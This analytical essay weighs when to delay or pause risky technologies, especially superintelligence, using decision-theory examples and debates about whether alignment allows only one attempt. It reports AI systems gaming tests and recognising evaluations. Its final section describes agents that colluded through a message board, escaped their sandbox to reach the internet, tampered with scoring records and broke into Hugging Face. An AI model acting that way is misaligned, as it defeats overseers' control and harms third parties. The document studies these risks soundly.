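Research rarely gives a perfect answer. Suppose that waiting reveals a share *d* of dangers and never raises a false alarm, and that the planner builds in the second period unless the research finds a danger. The chance that she builds is 1 − 0.1*d*, and the chance that she builds something dangerous is 0.1(1 − *d*). The expected value of waiting is then

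10(1 − 0.1*d*) − 150 × 0.1(1 − *d*) = 14*d* − 5.

This is more than 5 only if *d* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent, so research that would find two out of three dangers would not justify the delay. If the research also wrongly ruled out one in ten safe technologies, it would have to find about 78 per cent of the dangers to justify the delay.

This argument for delay therefore depends on what people can learn while they hold the technology back. If a danger would appear only after years of widespread use, *d* may be close to zero, and the argument fails even though the loss would be irreversible. The argument is stronger when indirect evidence is good, as it was for the ozone layer.

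A planner may have other reasons not to build. If the chance of danger were 20 per cent instead of 10, building now would have an expected value of −10, and she should refuse whether or not she expected to learn anything. Learning would then matter for deciding whether she should ever build.

### When the prospect of learning favours caution

According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The chapter also points out that the cost of a policy can be irreversible, just like the harm the policy is meant to prevent. The prospect of learning can then be a reason to postpone the precaution.

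Suppose that smoke from a factory has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and that harmful smoke would do 50 worth of damage in each of two periods. A filter costs 15, works perfectly and has no resale value. If no further evidence is coming, the owner should fit it now, since the expected damage without it is 20. But if scientists will know after one period whether the smoke is harmful, she can accept an expected loss of 10 in that period and then buy the filter only if it is needed, which adds 3 on average. The total of 13 is less than the 15 she would spend now, so she should wait. Waiting is better only because the damage in the first period is bearable. If that damage were 100, waiting would cost 23 on average, and she should fit the filter at once.

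Halting can also cause losses that are hard to reverse. A company that disbands a team of engineers may lose know-how that is as hard to recover as the money spent on the filter.

Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that people who expect to learn more should not always postpone what they cannot undo, although these examples suggest they should. Whether to wait depends on how the advantage of committing now varies with what people will later believe. In the first example, the advantage of building now is 10 if the planner will later be sure the technology is safe, 5 if she will still put the danger at 10 per cent, and −130 if she will be sure it is dangerous. She should build now if she will learn nothing, because the advantage is 5, but wait if she will learn the truth, because the advantage then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 130, or −4.

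The average can also move the other way. Suppose a vaccine plant costs 2 to build and 5 to run, and would save 30 if a new disease proved dangerous, which has a 10 per cent chance. If nobody will learn more about the disease, the plant is not worth building, because running it would cost 5 and save only 3 on average. If scientists will soon find out, the government can build the plant now and run it only if the disease is dangerous. Running it would then gain 30 − 5, or 25, so building it is worth 0.1 × 25 − 2, or 0.5, on average. The prospect of learning favours spending money now that the government cannot recover, because the plant lets it respond if the disease is dangerous.

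Most pollution decisions are about how much to emit, and people can adjust the amount later. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good that may cause damage in the future. They found that people who expect science to improve should use less of the good now only if their prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how much more someone saves when the future becomes less certain.

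Economists often assume that consumption *c* gives welfare of *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − *γ*), where a higher *γ* means more aversion to risk. Risk aversion is then *γ*/*c* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only when *γ* is below 1. The formula −1/*c*, used earlier to illustrate Weitzman's theorem, has a *γ* of 2. For people with that welfare function, expecting better science would be a reason to take less precaution now. Better information makes them safer by letting them adjust later, and they can respond by using more of the good in the meantime.

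The damage itself may still justify a great deal of prevention. But someone who says "we will know more in ten years" has not yet given a reason either to take precautions or to delay them.

### Trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that precaution often prevents the learning it relies on. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked "trial without error", the policy of allowing people to try something only if they already know that it will do no harm. He argued that people who had to know the outcome beforehand could never try anything, and would go on suffering from existing hazards because the improvements that might reduce those hazards begin as trials. He and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that suppressing a risk in one place may move it to people who are less used to coping with it.

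A variant of the first example shows when he is right. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a pilot at a tenth of full scale would reveal any danger. The pilot yields 1 in the first period. If the technology is dangerous, the pilot causes a loss of 15 and the planner stops. If it is safe, she builds at full scale and gets 10. The expected value is 1 − 1.5 + 9, or 8.5, which is far better than building now or waiting. A purely theoretical study would have to detect over 96 per cent of dangers to do as well.

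But this assumes that a tenth of the technology does a tenth of the harm. A virus that spreads after escaping from a small laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a large one. If the pilot could cause the whole loss of 150, its expected value would be 1 − 15 + 9, or −5, and the planner should not run it. Wildavsky's argument against trial without error is strongest for technologies that fail in small ways first, and weakest where one failure would leave nobody able to try again. His point about existing hazards holds in both cases, because the deaths they cause during a halt count against halting.

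In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what will need changing. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that forecasting would improve enough to solve this. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up early and cost little to fix.

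Suppose two kinds of power station each have a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that does 30 units of harm a year and becomes obvious after one year. The first kind yields 10 units of benefit a year for three years, but nobody can shut it down. The second yields 8 a year, but its owner can close it at any time.

| Station | If sound | If flawed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive, cannot close | 30 | −60 | 12 |
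| Less productive, can close | 24 | −22 | 14.8 |

The second station is the better choice although it produces a fifth less. Its advantage would disappear if the flaw took three years to show, or if the first year's harm were already intolerable.

Collingridge's advice is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know what will go wrong. It is harder to apply to a halt. Halting a technology early causes little disruption because few people depend on it yet, but the halt is hard to justify because few have seen what the technology does.

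### Learning in the laboratory and learning in the market

Two papers about AI reach different conclusions from this disagreement. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) favours gradual adoption. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, and some industries that had adopted it would then be unable to switch back. People learn over time whether this will happen, because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming.

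Their example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the new technology would then be stuck with it. The harm in an industry that used it would be one to five times that industry's output. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy lets the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

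If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60 years. People should adopt the technology more slowly even though it is better, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that misuse does more harm when a technology is more capable, and because faster growth makes a short delay less important compared with the distant future. They add that private companies will usually adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the harm.

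Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using the technology, and are more likely to discover it the more they use it. Suppose that full use for one period yields a benefit of 1 but causes a harm of 3 if the technology is harmful, which has a 35 per cent chance. A single period of use has an expected value of −0.05, so without learning nobody should adopt it. But if full use in the first period reveals any harm, and people can then stop, the expected value over two periods is −0.05 + 0.65, or 0.60. People should then adopt it at once, as they should at any probability of harm below 50 per cent. A formula in Gans's draft gives a higher limit, but this appears to be a sign error, because the payoffs he describes give 50 per cent.

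To justify holding the technology back for the first period in this example, laboratory research must find about 93 per cent of harms. Waiting is worth more than 0.60 only above that level.

Gans's conclusion is less one-sided if people cannot stop using what they have adopted. In the same example, adopting fully at once would then be worth −0.10, while the best first step, adopting at about 46 per cent of full scale, would be worth 0.10. If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, full adoption would be worthwhile even without learning, but people should adopt at only about 58 per cent of full scale in the first period. So when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing favours some early adoption where people would otherwise adopt nothing, and a smaller first step where they would otherwise adopt fully.

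The two papers differ on whether the speed of learning depends on how much people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does not, mostly for simplicity, and say that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They accept, however, that early adoption might help people learn. Irreversibility also matters, but it cannot explain their disagreement with Gans by itself, since Gans also finds that delay is best when adoption is irreversible and learning happens in a laboratory.

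Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans thinks laboratory learning works when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building materials. He expects it to work less well when people change their behaviour in response. No laboratory could show how schoolchildren will study after several years with a chatbot. But a developer can test an unreleased model to see whether it gives instructions for making a poison.

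Gans was also writing about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which a government could still change its policy. In his model, no outcome prevents the planner from reaching the second period. If a harm did prevent that, using the technology might provide the clearest evidence of the harm, but too late for anyone to act on it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

These models mostly leave out the people who die during the wait. Their deaths are central to Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette. He thinks everyone alive is in a similar position to the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing.

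He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he takes people to have 40 more years to live on average. With it, he supposes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

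(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33 per cent. The calculation also values the thousandth year of life as much as the coming one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If the welfare formula above applies to years of life, the threshold falls to about 93 per cent with a *γ* of 0.26, the value he takes from health economics. With a *γ* of 0.8, it falls to about 51 per cent, which is still a very high risk to accept but far below 97 per cent.

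### How long to wait

Most people who want to delay superintelligence do not want to wait forever. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a constant fraction each year, and asks how long to wait. He writes *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), *m*₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ for the risk of launching today and *r* for the rate at which that risk declines. The best delay is

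*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a 50 per cent risk today, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long delays are most worthwhile when research reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. If progress is very slow, people keep dying while the launch becomes hardly any safer, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. Deaths during that year offset about 1.25 points of the gain, because 2.5 per cent of people die and half of them would have survived the launch. After about nine years, another year would lower the risk by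 only 2 points, and deaths during that year would offset roughly all of the gain.

If the risk today is 95 per cent and falls by 2 per cent a year, the best delay is about 28 years. Bostrom finds that delays this long require a very high initial risk. The delays change when he accounts for a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after a successful launch and some aversion to risk, but the general pattern holds.

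He thinks progress is more likely to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it, because researchers could then study the system itself. This favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for a few months or years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The reasoning resembles the argument for learning by doing, except that it requires the system to exist but not yet be in general use.

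In another version of the model, researchers test the system as they improve it, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. These tests are better at distinguishing very different risks than similar ones. If a system is initially equally likely to have a 10 or a 50 per cent risk, three passes make the lower figure nearly six times as likely as the higher. If the two possible risks are 10 and 20 per cent, three passes make the lower figure only about 1.4 times as likely. Bostrom concludes that developers should adopt a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge would let the results change their decision, which is also true of the research in the first example.

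### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. By this standard, human extinction is as bad as the same number of separate deaths, even though nobody would be born afterwards. He leaves the wider view for later work, but notes that he found in earlier research that very long delays could be best if future generations count.

In his formula, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would replace the yearly death rate with the yearly risk that humanity dies out from some other cause. If that risk were 0.01 per cent, and the risk from launching started at 50 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would be about 60 years instead of 9.4. By then, launching would carry a risk of about 0.1 per cent. The 0.01 per cent is invented, but any figure far below the death rate gives a much longer delay.

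The surgery comparison is also weaker on this wider view, because a patient risks a life she would soon lose anyway, while humanity can outlive its present members. The comparison also leaves out consent, since people who would rather live out their 40 years could not refuse a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation.

Bostrom's argument is still a useful correction to the idea that waiting does no harm. Anyone who rejects it has to say how much weight future people should have, or why the benefits for those now alive would be smaller than he supposes. He also accepts that better medicine, even without superintelligence, could make a longer wait reasonable. If researchers were about to cut the death rate from ageing by 90 per cent, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. He does not claim that his models support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go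 wrong, such as becoming permanent by accident or moving the work to less careful developers.

### The value of one month's pause

Bostrom's simplest timing model puts all the danger at the moment of launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) spreads it over a period of development. The scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. A company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its models more capable and research that makes them safer. Operating the current model and moving to a stronger one are both dangerous, and a pause stops only the move to a stronger one.

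The numbers come mostly from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ. A 75 per cent probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Suppose the company pauses briefly, continues safety research at its usual level and then resumes exactly as before. The reduction in *H* for each month of pause is

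*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the rate at which research reduces later danger, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of operating the current model. At the start, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117.

The value then falls because the company's models become more capable, which makes operating them during a pause more dangerous, and because less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. The value reaches zero at month 15.9, after which a pause makes catastrophe more likely. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety during the pause, a month's pause is worth 0.255 at the start and remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

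In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual level, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan chose the figure of 8.3 per cent to produce this result, so it is not independent of the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk by about that much. The model's own contribution is the decline in the value of pausing over time. That value turns negative after month 15.9, regardless of the overall level of danger. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent instead of 75, each month would be worth about a thirteenth as much, but the value would still reach zero at the same point.

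If safety research achieved nothing, *m* would be zero, and every pause of this kind would only add danger.

### Early pauses and late pauses

Bostrom would do most of the waiting once a system is nearly ready, whereas in Gan's main scenario the earliest month of waiting is the most valuable. They disagree partly because Bostrom expects research to go much faster on the finished system. For the main scenario, Gan assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that what researchers learn from weak models protects fully against strong ones.

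In another of Gan's scenarios, safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers know loses its value as models become stronger. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2, but this lowers the risk of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 per cent to 27. Gan and Bostrom also disagree about how dangerous it is to hold a powerful system during a pause. Gan assumes that the company is already operating the system. In Bostrom's models, the unreleased system does no harm by itself, although he accepts that near-ready systems could make the world more dangerous.

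Gan's rule also assumes that the company resumes at its old pace. In his scenario, its computing power doubles every six months, so it could go faster after a pause. This could lower the risk, because the company would spend less time operating each dangerous model. If it did speed up, even a year's pause at the start in which nobody learned anything would lower the risk in the scenario by 4.7 percentage points. But that result assumes that moving to a stronger model quickly is no more dangerous than doing it slowly. If rushing caused more mistakes, the pause could raise the risk instead.

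Gan reports the danger and the loss to customers separately, and does not count people who die while waiting. Bostrom's standard of expected years of life can include those deaths. At full speed, a 25 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy 1,400 more years gives an expected 350 years. After a year's pause, the chance is 60 per cent, but 2.5 per cent of people have died in the meantime, so the expected figure is about 820 years. If the scenario were right, even someone who counted only existing people should want the early pause. The two papers differ more on how much researchers would learn in a year than on the value of that year.

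A regulator would need to know the same thing. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the hazard below about 5 per cent a month while delaying development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without any safety research, operating the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Reducing the danger to the regulator's limit would take 17.2 months even if the company put all its computing power into safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both goals.

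If it is at least 69 per cent as productive, one policy can keep both promises. The company spends a year entirely on safety, then repeats the original 18 months of development while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 69 per cent, this leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so a regulator who made both promises today would not know whether she could keep them.

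## Whether superintelligence allows only one attempt

In Gan's main scenario, lessons from weaker AI systems protect fully against stronger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think such lessons will fail when they matter most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people will have only one attempt at making superintelligence safe, and that an attempt using anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence.

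### The argument in four premises

The book is about alignment, which its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. The argument about a single attempt has four premises:

1. Developers can safely test alignment methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity.
2. The methods must also work on systems strong enough to overpower humanity.
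3. The two situations differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.
4. If the methods fail on a system that strong, nobody will be able to correct them.

If these are all true, developers cannot learn from the failure that matters most. They have to rely on indirect evidence from weaker systems, and the first strong system is the only full test.

The supplement compares testing an AI system while it is weak to making a colleague mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a good dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there shows little about what he would do with an army. A weak AI system would likewise gain nothing by turning on its developers, but a strong one might. Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume that the system has feelings; they say a chess program "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and lays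 traps.

Few people dispute that alignment methods must work on strong systems if someone builds them. But the four premises do not show that the single attempt would fail, since engineers sometimes succeed the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add that nobody understands AI well enough to succeed. Developers produce a system by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and they cannot read the system's goals from those numbers.

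The book also compares alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. A fault in a probe may appear only after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can respond, and a secure computer has to withstand an intelligent attacker. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) replies that analogies can support either side. For example, nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

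### Systems that are neither weak nor strong

The first premise divides AI systems into those that are safe to test and those that are not. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that many systems will be in between. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They point out that Microsoft would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not take over the world. If AI systems pass through a similar stage, people can observe problems and correct them, as they did with cars and aircraft. They add that language models have already become much easier to control because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

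A gradual increase in ability can lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a system's chance of taking over successfully rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and the system would try only once the chance passed 90 per cent. Its developers would see 90 days of good behaviour and then an attempt that would probably succeed.

Running many systems might improve developers' chances of seeing a premature attempt. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of making a visible attempt too early, developers would have a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But copies of one model are likely to behave alike, just as redundant machine parts with a common flaw are likely to fail together, so a thousand copies might reveal little more than one.

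Bostrom's proposal to pause when a system is finished but not yet released also conflicts with the first premise, because it works only if researchers can safely study a very powerful system.

### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier argues that the claim about a single attempt relies on a hidden assumption that present systems are so different from superintelligence that people can learn nothing useful from them. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal."

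Max Harms, also of MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Earlier space missions would be relevant, but there would still be only one chance. He thinks current alignment research is likewise useful but insufficient. People would learn something from a weak system that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with a system that could succeed.

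Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't make the final failure survivable. Collier seems to mean that people will have many chances to learn beforehand, which is compatible with having only one chance at the end. Whether those earlier lessons are enough depends on how similar the earlier systems are to the final one. The asteroid comparison may make learning from earlier attempts look easier than it is, because the same well-understood physical laws govern every spacecraft mission.

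In a comment on Harms's reply, Collier narrowed her objection. She said the book had set out to show that every present plan will fail, but that she would agree with the weaker claim that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. The disagreement therefore matters less to the case for a halt than it first appears, because a halt may be justified even if catastrophe is far from certain.

### How far weak systems resemble strong ones

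AI safety researchers have debated the third premise in online discussions of the book. Those who doubt it point out that a difference between two situations may not matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. They expect alignment methods to get worse gradually, if at all, so people would see increasingly large failures long before one that killed everyone. Some of them still fear that people will do too little about those failures.

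Their opponents answer that a system that can take over has a reason to misbehave that weaker systems lack. They also worry that systems might be able to reliably hide their aims at a much lower level of ability than they would need to take over. Developers would then see nothing wrong in systems between those two levels. They could study misbehaviour only in systems too weak to hide it, which might be poor guides to more capable ones.

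If AI systems became able to attempt a takeover before they could hide their aims, people would see clumsy attempts first. Whether that happens depends largely on which ability develops earlier. Researchers can already partly measure the ability to hide aims by checking how often a system behaves differently when it has signs that someone is watching.

Another worry is that developers may train a system not to show a particular kind of misbehaviour without removing its cause. The measured rate would then fall to zero, which would look like progress. This is hard to rule out, because removing the cause would produce the same measurement.

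### When a system recognises a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves the same way during the test as it would elsewhere. A driver who slows down for speed cameras will have a clean record on them even if he speeds elsewhere. If an AI system can tell a test from ordinary use, its good results may show only how it behaves in tests.

A long record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety if the system can recognise tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure normally put an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. But if the system recognises 99 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they give an upper bound of 10 per cent. Developers usually don't know how many tests a system has recognised, so they cannot easily correct for this.

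In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

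However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. In an extreme case, it could explain the whole improvement. If a model took covert actions 13 per cent of the time in tests it did not recognise and never in tests it recognised, training that did nothing except teach it to recognise 97 per cent of tests would lower the measured rate to about 0.4 per cent. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the measured rates alone do not rule it out.

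Developers can make tests resemble ordinary use more closely, or search inside the model for evidence that does not depend on its behaviour. These methods should help with many kinds of misbehaviour, but probably less with a takeover, because it is hard to stage a convincing opportunity to take over the world, and a capable system might notice that it was fake.

### Whether failure would be final

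Collier also questions the fourth premise. She thinks an AI system could not take over the world through intelligence alone, because it would also need materials, experiments and data. The biologists she consulted doubted that anyone could develop the biological weapons in stories of AI takeover without many slow experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but could not defeat humanity on their own.

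Kraus adds that people can make a takeover harder. Companies could guard their models more closely, laboratories could improve their security, and cheaper AI systems could monitor the powerful ones. Other advanced systems might also resist any system that tried to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those systems might cooperate with each other and exclude humans, since nobody would know how to align them either.

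Harms answers that the book is about a misaligned superintelligence that *can* take over. If one existed and tried to take over, its success would be final. This makes the fourth premise true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether anyone will build such a system and how much people would learn before then. Collier and Kraus give good reasons to think a failure could be severe without being final. Those reasons weaken as systems become more capable and people give them more control over factories, laboratories and computer networks.

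The phrase "one attempt" can also make the problem sound easier than it is. If people succeed with the first system capable of a takeover, they will have to succeed with the next one too, and they might have to keep succeeding many times without a single failure. Even a small risk in each generation could add up, as in the argument from ruin.

### Whether the argument is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues think the book's main fault is that no evidence could count against its theory. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, nobody can test it on existing systems. They say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them. Someone can always claim that the systems are hiding their motives, just as someone could claim that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

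The comparison works for the colleague because people know a great deal about human motives, and very few people poison their colleagues. Nobody has similar knowledge about advanced AI. If a system would behave well in ordinary use whether or not it was dangerous, its good behaviour is no evidence either way, and the answer depends on what people already believed, which is what the two sides disagree about. So Barnett and his co-authors are right that the book should not treat good behaviour as evidence for its view, but they cannot treat it as strong evidence for theirs.

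The book's claim is falsifiable in a narrow sense, since someone could build a superintelligence with present methods and see whether anyone survived, but no one could reasonably run that test. People can still test parts of a claim when testing the whole would be too dangerous, as physicists did when they looked to old stars for evidence about whether the Large Hadron Collider was safe.

Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The probability that all four happen is about 66 per cent. If experiments showed that one of the steps had only a 30 per cent chance, that probability would fall to about 22 per cent. Evidence against one necessary step can therefore greatly weaken the argument, while evidence for a step has less effect because the untested steps may still fail.

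The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore too strong, but Barnett and his co-authors identify a real problem in how the book uses evidence. The book's supplement lists harmful behaviour by current systems, including cheating on programming tasks and flattering users, as evidence that AI has "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors reply that these are familiar human faults. If both theories can explain the same behaviour after it happens, it supports neither. Each side would be more convincing if it said in advance what would change its mind. One suggestion from the online discussions is that developers should reduce failures in their current safety tests almost to zero before building anything stronger, but that would not be enough if the systems could recognise the tests.

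### Hume and the limits of argument

Another objection draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience, and who warned in the essay *Of Commerce* (1752) against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together". Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so on this view nobody can be confident about what it would do. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, a figure Hume would presumably have thought far too precise.

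Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* gives one answer in a parable about a fraudulent investment fund. The fund's spokesman says everyone who invested has received 144 per cent of their money back after two years, and he tells doubters to trust this evidence instead of their theories about the fund's finances. But a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money would have the same record until it collapsed. Anyone who expects the payments to continue also relies on a theory about where the money comes from.

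Hume similarly argued that no reasoning can prove the future will resemble the past, although people cannot help expecting it to. If experience with chatbots is too limited to show that superintelligence would be deadly, it is also too limited to show that superintelligence would be safe.

A prediction also doesn't need experience of the event it describes. Astronomers can predict the path of a newly discovered comet because they have tested their theory of gravity on other objects. The Humean objection is strongest for AI, because no theory of how AI systems acquire goals has a comparable record. The objection is a good reason to distrust estimates of both 99.5 per cent and close to zero, but it doesn't justify going ahead, because a wide range of plausible probabilities may still lie entirely above the threshold for a halt.

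### Studying the steps before extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes studying the steps that could lead to a catastrophe instead of estimating the probability of extinction. In one sequence, a dangerous AI process has effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to recover. The paper stresses that each step needs its own evidence. For example, showing that AI could cause a severe disaster doesn't show that it could kill people scattered all over the world.

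They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them. They write it as the difference between two quantities, but accept that there is no agreed way to measure either. Knowing whether the gap is growing would not show whether control is adequate, because a growing gap might have started with a large margin of control and a constant gap might already be too wide.

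Some narrower quantities are easier to measure. Researchers could record how often monitors catch forbidden behaviour and how long people take to respond, which would give evidence about whether people could stop a failure before it became final. They could also check whether a correction that works on one model still works on a more capable one, and compare a system's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour elsewhere. Those results would give evidence about whether weak systems resemble strong ones.

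Even a long series of good results, like a manufacturer's record with earlier products, would be good evidence about the next system only if that system were similar to the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would be.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the causes to May, when OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI had intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, one left a message asking other agents for a missing file. Agents later used such messages to share information, including ways to reach the internet.

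An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The company rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests of the models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had restored both the message board and their internet access by 8 July, the day the rebuild finished. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and the next day connected it with the break-in.

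The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer but kept going because they had wrongly inferred that the scoring program would also check how they found it. None of the extra activity improved their scores. One agent noted in its reasoning that the action was unauthorised, and paused until another agent told it in a message to proceed.

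OpenAI invited three people from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent a total of six days at the company, according to the organisations' *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used the message board. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, writes in his summary of the investigation that agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, partly by trying to tamper with records.

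Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop notes that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident, so its origins fell outside that period. A reader who commented on the *Brief independent investigation* wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air accidents. This matters because, according to Downer, airliners owe much of their reliability to what manufacturers learn from thorough investigations.

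### What each side can learn from it

People who expect repeated chances to learn can cite the incident. The agents caused harm, but people stopped them, studied their written reasoning and published some of the causes. The agents were also imperfect conspirators and sometimes interfered with each other's work. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company has since strengthened its monitoring and its separation of test systems from the internet.

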